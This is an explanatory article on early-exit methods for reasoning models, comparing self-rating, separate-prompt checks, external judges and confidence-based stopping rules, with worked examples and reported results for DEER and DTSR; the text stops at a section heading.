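# Who should judge whether a model has reasoned enough: self-evaluation, outside stopping criteria and separate evaluators

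## The stopping decision and the possible judges

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. Like every language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. The intermediate work, called the reasoning trace, appears between two markers. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks results. The closing marker is called the end-of-thinking token, and the answer follows it. This token is an ordinary entry in the model's vocabulary, and the trace ends when the model produces it, without a separate component controlling the length.

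Training helps to explain why traces run long. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described how it trained a widely studied family of reasoning models. The first, R1-Zero, attempted problems with checkable answers and received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing its working between the right markers. Traces grew throughout training, into the thousands of tokens, although the reward had no term for length or for stopping at the right moment. The only limit was a cap on output of 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after that. Other developers have since added length penalties, which shorten traces on average, but the model still has to end each trace at some point.

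Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, defined it as excessive computation on questions that are exceptionally simple or whose answer is already evident. One model wrote 13 solutions to the sum in the title, including conversions to binary and Roman numerals, although the first solution was correct and took 39 of the 901 tokens. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes the opposite fault, underthinking, in which the model abandons promising lines of reasoning too soon. Its reasoning can still be very long, because it may jump between many lines and finish none of them, so length alone is a poor guide to whether a model has reasoned enough.

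### The four parts of an early-exit method

Early exit means ending the trace before the model would have ended it. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) breaks every such method into four parts: a checkpoint function S, which picks the moments to look at the trace; a verifier π, which measures something at those moments; a stopping rule G, which turns the measurement into a decision; and a stopping intervention τ, which ends the trace. For a question x and the trace so far r, the method checks when S(x, r) = 1, computes u = π(x, r), and stops when G(u, r) = 1. It then appends τ, and the model writes its answer from x, r and τ. An earlier survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), makes a similar but coarser division between when a method checks and what condition must hold for it to exit.

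Methods differ in when they check whether to stop and in the rule they use to decide. *FlashThink* (Jiang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) checks whenever the model writes one of a set of delimiters that cut the trace into chunks. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) checks at words such as "Wait", which often mark a change of thought. Other methods check every 32, 64 or 128 tokens. Frequent checks use more computation, but infrequent ones can miss the best place to stop. The reasoning usually stops when a measure crosses a threshold or when several checks in a row give the same result.

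The usual way to end a reasoning trace early is to insert the end-of-thinking token. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where the model generates this token itself from cases where an early-exit method or a token limit forces it in. After a forced token, the model may keep reasoning in the space meant for the answer, in which case stopping early saves less computation than it appears to.

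The judge belongs to the second part of the scheme. Published methods tend to differ in several parts at once, so when one method beats another, a better judge is only one possible reason.

### One problem and its judges

In an invented example, a model must find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the six multiples of 15 that are in both groups, and reaches 47 at token 150. It then writes "Wait" and subtracts the six again, because they were counted twice and the question excludes them entirely. This gives the correct answer, 41, at token 220. After a second "Wait", the model recounts, finding 27 numbers divisible only by 3 and 14 divisible only by 5, and gets 41 again at token 320. It then writes "Alternatively" and counts in blocks of fifteen, with the same result. At token 520 it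 closes the trace and answers 41. The scores below are also invented and are not evidence for or against any judge.

The generator can itself judge when it has reasoned enough, through its natural stop. In this case, that yields a correct answer and 300 tokens of repetition. Commercial systems also rely on the natural stop. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a model that decides on each request whether to think and how much. An effort setting with five levels serves as soft guidance.

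In-stream self-rating makes the judgment explicit. At a checkpoint, a controlling program appends a request to the unfinished trace, asking the model to rate from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning so far is sufficient for a final answer. To the model, everything above the request is its own unfinished work. The model continues the text with a number, and the program then either ends the trace or deletes the request and lets the reasoning resume. If the model writes 85 after the 47 and 100 after the first 41, a threshold of 95 ends the trace at token 220. The scale can also be verbal. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) puts several methods into a common notation, including PromptConf, in which the model chooses among ten grades from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

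In a separate-prompt check, the program copies the question and the trace into a new prompt and asks the same model that wrote the trace to rate it as a reader. The model must process the trace again from the start, because the KV cache (stored computation that lets a model continue a text without reprocessing the earlier part) works only for the original sequence. If the ratings are 60 after the 47, 90 after the first 41 and 100 after the recount, the reasoning stops at token 320.

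An external judge is a different model that also reads the trace. Jiang and colleagues give a verification model the question and the trace so far after each chunk, and it returns true or false. The judge can be smaller than the generator, so each check takes less compute. In the example, the judge overlooks the words "but not by both" and accepts the reasoning at token 150, so the user receives 47.

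Outside criteria don't rely on any model's judgment. The simplest is a token limit, known as budget forcing. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final Answer:" once the trace reaches a set length. With a limit of 200 tokens, the model would be cut off in the middle of its correction and would answer 47.

Most other criteria need a trial answer, which the program gets from the model partway through the trace. Dynasor, another method that Tan and colleagues describe in their notation, collects trial answers at regular intervals and stops once they agree. If it checks every 100 tokens and requires three matching answers, the trial answers might be 53, 47, 41, 41 and 41, and it would stop at token 500. If each trial answer takes ten tokens, the five checks would use 50 tokens to save 20.

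DEER, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses token confidence as its stopping criterion. For each token of the trial answer, the program takes the highest probability that the model assigns to any candidate, then averages these values. Suppose the two digits of 47 have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.90. Their average, 0.92, is below a threshold of 0.95, so the reasoning continues. At the next check, the digits of 41 have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, which average 0.975, so the trace ends at token 220. A related criterion stops the reasoning when entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the candidates, is low.

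A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) estimates how likely an intermediate answer is to be correct, and the program stops the reasoning when the estimate passes a threshold. Training the probe requires examples whose correctness is known.

### Whose signal, and from what position

The labels "self-evaluation" and "outside criterion" overlap in practice. Token confidence uses the model's own probabilities, but people decided to use a trial answer, an average and a threshold. Yang and colleagues present DEER, which uses this method, as a way for models to "self-truncate" their reasoning, while *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the handcrafted or statistical criteria. Explicit self-rating is also partly designed, because somebody has to word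 the request and set the threshold. A probability-based criterion can also come from outside the generator. If the generator's probabilities are unavailable, a smaller model can read the trace and supply the entropy instead.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the labels and sort verifiers by the evidence they use: internal states, complete trial answers, or neither. This helps estimate how much computation a verifier needs, but it puts token confidence and Jiang and colleagues' external judge in the same class, so it doesn't show who is judging.

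Two questions are better kept apart, because answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether the stopping rule uses a verdict that the generator states, a quantity that a designer computes, or a verdict from another model. The second is whether that signal arises inside the unfinished trace or comes from a reader who receives the trace. Xiang and colleagues raised both questions together in their work on a method called DTSR.

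| Judge or criterion | Source of the signal | Position | Exit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural stop | Generator, by closing the trace | Inside the trace | Token 520, answer 41 |
| In-stream self-rating | Generator, stated verdict | Inside the trace | Token 220, answer 41 |
| Separate-prompt check | Generator, stated verdict | Reader of the trace | Token 320, answer 41 |
| External judge | Another model, stated verdict | Reader of the trace | Token 150, answer 47 |
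| Token confidence | Generator's probabilities, designed measure | Trial answer inside the trace | Token 220, answer 41 |
| Answer agreement | Generator's trial answers, designed measure | Trial answers inside the trace | Token 500, answer 41 |
| Token limit | Designer alone | None | Token 200, answer 47 |

Comparing in-stream self-rating with a separate-prompt check changes only the judge's position, and comparing a separate-prompt check with an external judge changes only the model. An experiment that compares in-stream self-rating with an external judge changes both, so either change could explain a difference in the results.

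### Errors and measures

A method can stop too early or too late. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, frame the choice at any point of a trace as a comparison between the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops now and the probability that the final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping too early forfeits a later improvement, as at token 150 of the example. Stopping too late can simply waste tokens, as the model did after token 220. It can also destroy a correct answer, which Zhou and colleagues call harmful overthinking. This would have happened if the model had made a mistake while counting in blocks of fifteen and changed its answer to 42. If the model would never have solved the problem, stopping at a wrong answer saves tokens and loses nothing, so it does not count as stopping too early.

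Accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer. Token count is a proxy for compute, and Nguyen and colleagues include the tokens of the trace, the final answer, the checks and the trial answers. Counting only the trace would make the agreement rule above appear to save tokens that it did not save. Accuracy and token count have to be read together, because a method can keep full accuracy by never intervening or use very few tokens by stopping at once.

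Other measures describe the judge itself. One is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. If a judge accepts 10 of 40 wrong answers, its rate is 25%, however many correct answers it also evaluates. A judge that rejects every answer has a rate of zero but would never end a trace, so reports also need to give the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

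AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to judges that give scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. Suppose two correct answers score 90 and 70, and two wrong ones score 80 and 40. Each correct answer can be paired with each wrong one, which gives four pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

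A judge is well calibrated if its scores match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. Expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighted by group size. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.97 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but with a threshold of 0.95 it accepts all the wrong answers too.

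## Theory: what the judge must estimate and when separation can help

A model should keep reasoning as long as the expected gain in correctness is worth more than the tokens it costs. Comparing the two requires a common unit, so the theory puts a price on each token, written λ (lambda): the amount of accuracy that someone would give up to save one token. Zhou and colleagues write the value of continuing as

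Φ − π − λE[K]

π is the probability of a correct answer if the model stops now, Φ is the probability if it continues, and E[K] is the expected number of tokens still to come. The model should stop once Φ − π is no larger than λE[K]. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces this principle to Russell and Wefald, who argued in 1991 that an agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation is worth the resources it uses.

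How much the time spent reasoning matters depends on the user. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that must decide whether a fruit is edible. A correct answer is useless if the fruit spoils while the agent reasons, but a botanist compiling an encyclopedia can wait. Two systems with identical estimates can therefore be right to stop at different points.

### Commitment and verdict

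Zhou and colleagues call π the commitment and Φ the verdict. The verdict here is a forecast of whether the eventual answer will be correct, not a judge's ruling on the trace. Developers often train probes to predict whether a trace will end correctly, and these probes estimate only the verdict. Zhou and colleagues prove that the verdict cannot determine when to stop, however accurate the forecast is.

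The proof relies on an exact forecast being a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If the forecast is 0.90 but everything known so far implies that it will average 0.85 after the next paragraph, it should already be 0.85. An exact forecast already includes any foreseeable benefit or harm from continuing, so only new information changes it. A steady forecast is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

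The commitment can have a predictable trend, which Zhou and colleagues call drift. The current answer becomes the final answer when the trace ends, so the total drift still expected equals Φ − π. If two traces both have a verdict of 0.50 but have commitments of 0.75 and 0.25, stopping gains 25 percentage points on the first and loses 25 on the second.

Zhou and colleagues showed that an answer forced partway through reasoning can be much less accurate than the one the model would reach if it continued. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model held a correct answer and inserted a sentence telling it that it had made an error and that a certain wrong answer was right. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was correct in only 32.2% of cases. When they let the model continue, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the misleading sentence.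 Stopping right after the inserted sentence would therefore have lowered accuracy by about 61 percentage points.

The model seldom lost a correct answer when it continued reasoning without intervention. Zhou and colleagues selected 379 places in its reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it had a correct answer, and sampled four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 of the 379 cases. An ideal rule, which had access to the correct answers and stopped each trace at its best checkpoint, raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 for one with 7 billion. It also saved 39% of the tokens. Even a perfect judge would therefore mostly save computation for these models. The experiments cover only mathematics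 and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so accuracy gains may matter more or less relative to computation savings in other domains or larger models.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why longer traces can look harmful when they are not. Researchers often plot accuracy at each length among the traces still running. Traces on easy problems finish early, so the remaining traces increasingly come from hard problems. In the smaller model, this accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, although the traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points.

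### A worked example

Suppose traces A and B both have a verdict of 0.90 and would each run for another 3,000 tokens. A has a commitment of 0.80 and B has one of 0.90.

Continuing A for 3,000 tokens should raise the probability of a correct answer by 0.10, or one percentage point per 300 tokens. A should continue if we require a smaller gain than this to justify the extra tokens, and stop if we require a larger one. Continuing B should add nothing, so B should stop if we require any gain at all.

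| Price per token | Cost of 3,000 tokens | Value of continuing A | Value of continuing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.00005 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

A judge that estimates only the verdict gives both traces 0.90, whereas one that estimates only the commitment can tell them apart. But the second judge would still give A 0.80 if further reasoning had no chance of improving the answer. Most of the judges introduced earlier are closer to this second kind. For example, token confidence in a trial answer concerns the current answer.

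A high threshold on the commitment can still work fairly well, because no probability exceeds 1. At a commitment of 0.98, continuing can add at most 0.02, which is less than the 0.03 penalty for 3,000 tokens at the lower rate. A low commitment is much less informative, because the model may be about to find the solution or may have no chance of finding it.

The example compares stopping now with running to the natural end, but a controller can also stop in between. If B's commitment were going to rise to 0.96 after 500 tokens and then fall back to 0.90, generating those 500 tokens would be worthwhile at the lower token penalty, because the gain of 0.06 would exceed the penalty of 0.005. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the commitment has no drift at any point, expected correctness is the same wherever the trace stops, so waiting gains nothing. Waiting can help, however, when the system has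 a third choice, such as passing the problem to a stronger solver. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares that situation to a stock option, which has value even if the expected price of the stock never changes, because the holder can decide after seeing more.

### Learning the stopping rule

Several groups now train controllers on this trade-off directly. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing at the end of each paragraph, where the value of stopping is the current probability of a correct answer. The value of continuing is the expected value of the next position, assuming good decisions from there on, minus a penalty for the tokens needed to reach it. The controller should stop when stopping is worth at least as much as continuing.

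They prove that a fixed threshold on the commitment can do arbitrarily worse than this rule, even if the commitment is known exactly. The proof uses two equally likely situations with the same commitment. For example, suppose the commitment is 0.01 and each further token subtracts 0.001 from the payoff. In the first situation, one more token produces the correct answer, so continuing is worth 0.999. In the second, the model writes 1,000 more tokens and is still wrong, so continuing is worth −1. A threshold must treat the two alike, so the best it can achieve is 0.01, by stopping in both. The optimal rule continues only in the first and averages about 0.50. Lowering the shared commitment makes the ratio between these two payoffs arbitrarily large.

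To train the controller, Ehab and colleagues forced an answer after every paragraph of the recorded traces, graded each answer and rewarded correctness minus a penalty for tokens used. The reasoning model stayed fixed. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 3,377 tokens on average and reached 77.4% accuracy without early exit. A correctness classifier with OS-Pruner's architecture and a fixed threshold cut this to 2,247 tokens at 76.9%, and OS-Pruner cut it to 1,325 tokens at 78.1%. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, OS-Pruner saved only 6.9% of the tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 92.3% to 89.4%.

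OS-Pruner needs a separately trained controller for each token price. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with BELT, which learns to predict outcomes before it applies a price. A probe on the model's internal activations estimates four probabilities: that the current answer is correct, that the final answer will be correct, that a correct answer will be available at some later point, and that the current and final answers are the same. A linear rule then uses these estimates to decide whether to stop. When the token price is high, the fitted rule stops where expected final correctness is low relative to current correctness, much as the inequality requires.

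BELT's results also give some idea of how much the forecast helps. When allowed to lose one point of accuracy, BELT saved 9 to 17 percentage points more tokens than a rule that used only current correctness and trace length. BELT's single probe saved about as many tokens as OS-Pruner's five controllers on one model (46.0% against 45.2%) and somewhat more on another (54.1% against 49.9%). Re-FORC similarly predicts how the expected reward will grow with each additional block of tokens. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same mathematics to models that repeatedly revise their own code.

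### What a second reading can add

None of this theory requires a separate judge. When the same model checks a trace in a separate prompt, it receives the question and the trace, which the in-stream judge already has in its context. The two judges also have the same weights, and so the same background knowledge. Moving the trace to a new prompt therefore adds no evidence about whether its answer is correct.

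The data processing inequality is a general result in information theory. As *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains, it means that processing a measurement cannot give a perfectly rational observer new information about the thing measured. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from rereading its own trace in a fresh prompt.

Real models have limited computation, so the result need not hold for them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a particular observer can extract, and shows that computation can create information in this sense. For instance, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but most observers can use that fact only after somebody has factored the product. A fresh prompt may likewise help a model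 extract information already in the trace. If a separate judge does better, the gain must therefore come from removing a bias, from a better prompt format or, with an external judge, from different weights, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

If the cause is bias, a model accepts a trace too readily because the trace is its own work. Changing only the apparent author should then change the rating, and some experiments test this. Telling the model in the fresh prompt that it wrote the trace should also remove the benefit of separation. If the bias adds ten points to every rating of the model's own work, a higher threshold corrects this without a second prompt, and AUROC stays the same. Separation improves AUROC only if the bias inflates some ratings more than others, for instance by favouring convincing wrong answers.

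A fresh prompt also gives the judge new instructions and often room to write out a check before giving a rating. If these help, the benefit should appear whoever wrote the trace, and it should disappear when the in-stream judge gets the same instructions and number of tokens. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much format alone can matter by having models judge their own answers in several ways and keeping only the answers that passed. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, filtering by the probability of the label "Correct" raised accuracy by 5.3 points, asking for a written justification and a score out of ten raised it by 2.8, and requiring answers to pass both checks raised it by 7.7. All of these were separate checks, so the results do not show whether an in-stream judge would have done worse.

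The information argument does not cover an external judge, which brings its own knowledge. If the benefit comes from different weights, a fresh prompt to the same model should help little, while a model with different weaknesses should help more. Song and colleagues found that filtering worked better with a more capable judging model but worse with a more capable generating model, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a limit that adding critics cannot overcome if they all miss the same errors. Getting past it takes something new, such as independent training data, a tool or a formal check.

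Even an accurate separate judge can make decisions worse. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) constructs an example with 1,000 conclusions, 100 of which rest on sound reasoning. The agent uses an internal signal to keep 140 of them, including 95 of the sound ones. A self-assessment without access to this signal classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly, but it rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, including 57 sound ones. Giving it a veto would therefore do more harm than good. The value of a veto depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with the generator, which overall accuracy does not measure.

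Agolli proposes sending disputed conclusions for further checking instead of discarding them. A stopping judge can do something similar by letting the trace continue. Zhou and colleagues found that continuing seldom loses a correct answer, so rejecting a correct answer usually just uses extra tokens, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the trace when the model might still have corrected it.

### When judging is easier than solving

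A common argument for using a model as a judge is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is the change in accuracy when a model's answers are filtered or reweighted by a judge's scores. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 52% of those that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 12 percentage points. When the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is the same as verifier gain.

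Checking an answer is usually said to be easier than finding one because finding one requires search. Solving a sudoku means finding one arrangement among many, while checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about deduction, where a solver must discover a whole chain of valid steps but a checker can test the steps it is given. Anyone with a reliable check can also solve the problem by proposing candidates until one passes. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes, the advantage of checking is therefore that it avoids this search. Whether efficient methods can always avoid it is the P versus NP question.

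A check that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers with its own checks added 17.0 points. The models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. The smallest models also generally failed to improve their results on mathematics problems by judging their own answers.

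Factual questions offer less room for improvement, because a model that has never learned a fact may also be unable to recognise it. On Natural Questions, the same 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly, but filtering added less than one point. However, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, although this difference usually disappeared with more training. After they taught a model an updated fact, it often accepted both the old answer and the new one. Their tests supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers. Models may find it harder to reject their own mistakes, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

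*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that some tasks have no efficient check. In creative writing, a judge can only estimate quality, so choosing the highest-rated text improves the average result without guaranteeing a good one. Difficult mathematics falls between these tasks and those that are easy to check. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that frontier models judged a larger share of their own solution steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the bar is low because a judge that approved every step would already match the share written correctly.

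Training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it a better judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in the largest model, hardly changed in the smallest and fell from 59.8% to 55.2% in the third.

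The generation-verification gap compares solving with judging, and a model can do both within one trace. A large gap is therefore a reason to have a judge, but that judge need not be separate. The gap applies only to answers that already exist. To decide whether to continue, a judge must also estimate what this particular generator would do with more tokens. A stronger external model may detect a wrong answer immediately but be unable to predict whether the generator could ever correct it.

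## Asking a model whether its reasoning so far is enough

In DTSR (Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning), a reasoning model scores its own unfinished trace in a new prompt. Xiang and colleagues presented the method at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. They built it as an alternative to DEER and used it to test whose signal a stopping rule should rely on and where the judging should take place. One of their two main comparisons examines DEER's components separately.

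### DEER and its trial answers

Yang and colleagues first measured how much of its reasoning a model needs. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finish its reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME, split each trace at words such as "Wait", and made the model answer from the first 20% to 90% of the pieces. For about 75% of the problems, at least one shortened trace led to a correct answer, and for 36.7%, a cut in the first half of the trace was enough. Stopping every trace at the best point would have saved 40% of the computation and raised accuracy by 11%. Finding that point requires knowing the correct answer, so DEER uses token probabilities instead.

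When the model writes "Wait", the program replaces the word with a phrase that introduces a final answer, and the model fills in an answer box with a trial answer. If the average token confidence in this answer is above 0.95, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise the program deletes the trial answer, restores "Wait" and lets the reasoning continue.

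On four DeepSeek models, DEER shortened the output by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. At ICLR 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that traces were 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy was 0.3 to 5.0 points higher across 11 models and 10 benchmarks.

Some of DEER's early gains probably came from a weak baseline. In Yang and colleagues' first experiments, the model always took the most probable next token, and in one example without DEER it kept checking its work in a loop and never answered. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and DEER raised this to 59.1%. In *Think Just Enough*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) ran the same model with random sampling, and it scored 62.1% without early exit and 63.8% with DEER. A token limit that forces an answer can also cut off an endless loop.

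The choice of checkpoint also affected the results. When Yang and colleagues checked the 14-billion-parameter model at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", traces were split into an average of 10 pieces instead of 34. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, and the average output grew from 2,180 to 2,653 words. The confidence measure was the same in both cases, so a three-point gap between two early-exit methods could come from where they check rather than how they measure confidence. On MATH-500, confidence thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results, but 0.90 lowered accuracy considerably.

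Token confidence measures how predictable the trial answer is from the text before it. A model that has just derived a wrong answer may be almost certain to repeat it. In the counting example, the trace already contains the number 47 when the program asks for a trial answer, so a high probability for 47 would show only that the model has settled on it. Token confidence can also mislead for long answers such as computer programs, where many tokens follow fixed patterns and have probabilities close to 1. Yang and colleagues found that averaging over these tokens hides the model's uncertainty about the few tokens that decide whether the program works.

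*DEER* (2025) describes two changes for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of reasoning models, in its code repository, because these models were overconfident in their trial answers. The first change replaces the ordinary average of the token probabilities with the geometric mean, which falls further when a single token is uncertain. For example, if nine tokens of an answer have a probability of 1 and a tenth has 0.55, the ordinary average is 0.955, which passes the threshold, but the geometric mean is 0.942, which fails. The second change also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking token itself after the trial answer. Otherwise, the reasoning continues.

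### DTSR step by step

To decide when DTSR should check whether the model has reasoned enough, Xiang and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces by appending the end-of-thinking token. They marked the earliest sentence after which the answer was correct. The model often followed this sentence by questioning or checking its work, so they chose six cues to trigger DTSR's check: "Wait", "Alternative", "Alternatively", "But wait", "But let me" and "But let's".

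When one of these cues appears, DTSR checks the trace only if the model has written at least 64 tokens since the last check, because cues often come close together and checking at each one would mostly give the same result. DTSR then copies the question and the trace into a new prompt and asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that the trace is sufficient to solve the question. The prompt defines 100 as sufficient to reach the final answer without more reasoning. It also supplies an empty thinking block and the word "Confidence:", so the model has to give a number without reasoning first.

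If the score reaches the threshold of 100, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token into the original trace and the model answers. Otherwise the model resumes reasoning from the cue. The published algorithm requires a score above the threshold, which is impossible when the threshold is 100. In the worked example, however, the model gives its trace 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth, and the reasoning stops there.

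The prompt contains a question about whether the trace is sufficient, but no instruction to look for mistakes. A complete but wrong derivation could therefore deserve a high score if the question is taken literally. The score also doesn't predict what further reasoning would achieve, so it is closer to an estimate of the commitment than of the verdict.

Xiang and colleagues tested DTSR on three sizes of Qwen3 and ran each dataset three times. The averages below cover GPQA Diamond and four sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions.

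| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9%, 6,510 tokens | 79.3%, 4,532 tokens | 81.0%, 4,428 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4%, 5,761 tokens | 83.0%, 4,367 tokens | 84.8%, 3,748 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7%, 5,638 tokens | 83.1%, 4,318 tokens | 84.6%, 4,010 tokens |

DTSR used 32.0%, 34.9% and 28.9% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and accuracy changed by −0.9, +0.4 and −0.1 points. With DTSR, Qwen3-8B used 53% fewer tokens on MATH-500 but only 10% fewer on GPQA Diamond. Lower thresholds on MATH-500 made the model stop too early and reduced accuracy.

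At all three model sizes, DTSR used fewer tokens than DEER and was 1.5 to 1.8 points more accurate on average. But the two methods also differ in their cues and in the minimum distance between checks, and Yang and colleagues' own comparison showed how much checkpoints can matter. NoWAIT, a baseline with no judge, prevents the model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". It came within 0.2 points of DEER's accuracy on every model and within 7% of its token count. DEER was therefore not a strong representative of outside criteria in this test.

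Training the generator can also narrow the gap. On four of the benchmarks, a version of Qwen3-14B trained to finish earlier with S-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 90.1% using 3,170 tokens, while DTSR scored 88.7% using 3,246. DTSR's advantage is that it leaves the model unchanged.

DTSR needs no trial answer, so it also works on tasks that have no short answer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it cut the output by more than half with a small loss of accuracy. In one case, the response shrank from 10,596 tokens to 824. Xiang and colleagues also applied it to an open-ended question about how life would adapt if gravity halved, but one example is not enough to show whether DTSR preserves the quality of such answers.

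### What the latency figures compare

Each separate check makes the model read the trace again, so a shorter trace does not guarantee a faster response. Xiang and colleagues therefore measured the time from question to answer.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 3.1 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| DEER | 4.2 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| DTSR | 1.9 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

DTSR cut the time taken by 39% on MATH-500 and by 25% on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, even including the time spent on its checks. DEER took longer than full reasoning, although it wrote far fewer tokens.

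This does not mean that a trial answer takes longer to obtain than a self-rating, because the implementation of DEER waited until every problem in a batch had reached a checkpoint before evaluating any, which left the hardware idle. DTSR let some problems continue while it checked others, and its 64-token minimum avoided many checks. Both changes would also work with token confidence. Yang and colleagues ran DEER with different software and measured times 43% to 47% shorter than full reasoning.

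On MATH-500, responses took longer when the minimum interval between checks was too short or too long. Intervals below 64 tokens added checks but left the length of the trace almost unchanged. Longer intervals missed good stopping points, and the extra reasoning took more time than the reduction in checks saved.

### Confidence against the closing token

The version of DEER for Qwen3 stops only if the trial answer has a high confidence score and the model then produces the end-of-thinking token. Xiang and colleagues tested these conditions separately on MATH-500. DEER-1 uses only the confidence score, while DEER-2 ignores the score and stops whenever the model produces the token after a trial answer. DEER-1 was the least accurate of the three versions. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model's intrinsic self-evaluation is more reliable than externally designed criteria.

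The result is a good reason not to rely on token confidence alone, at least with Qwen3, but it does not really compare self-evaluation with an outside criterion, because both variants use probabilities that the same model assigns to its next tokens. DEER-1 uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and DEER-2 uses the probability of what comes after them. Both also depend on a prompt that people wrote to extract a trial answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that the model learned in training when to close a trace, so the closing token may indicate whether the work looks complete. The probability of an answer's digits does not necessarily indicate this once the trace has stated them.

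Stopping later could also explain part of the difference. A rule that stops later usually loses fewer correct answers, and raising DEER-1's threshold would make it stop later. Comparing the two rules' accuracies would show which signal is better only if both used the same number of tokens.

In DEER-2, a model that overthinks goes thousands of tokens without producing the end-of-thinking token, yet the same token is a useful signal once the program has made the model state an answer. After writing "Wait", a model tends to continue reasoning, whatever the state of the solution. Some overthinking may therefore come from how the trace happens to continue, rather than from the model being unable to recognise that it has finished.

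### The same question inside the trace

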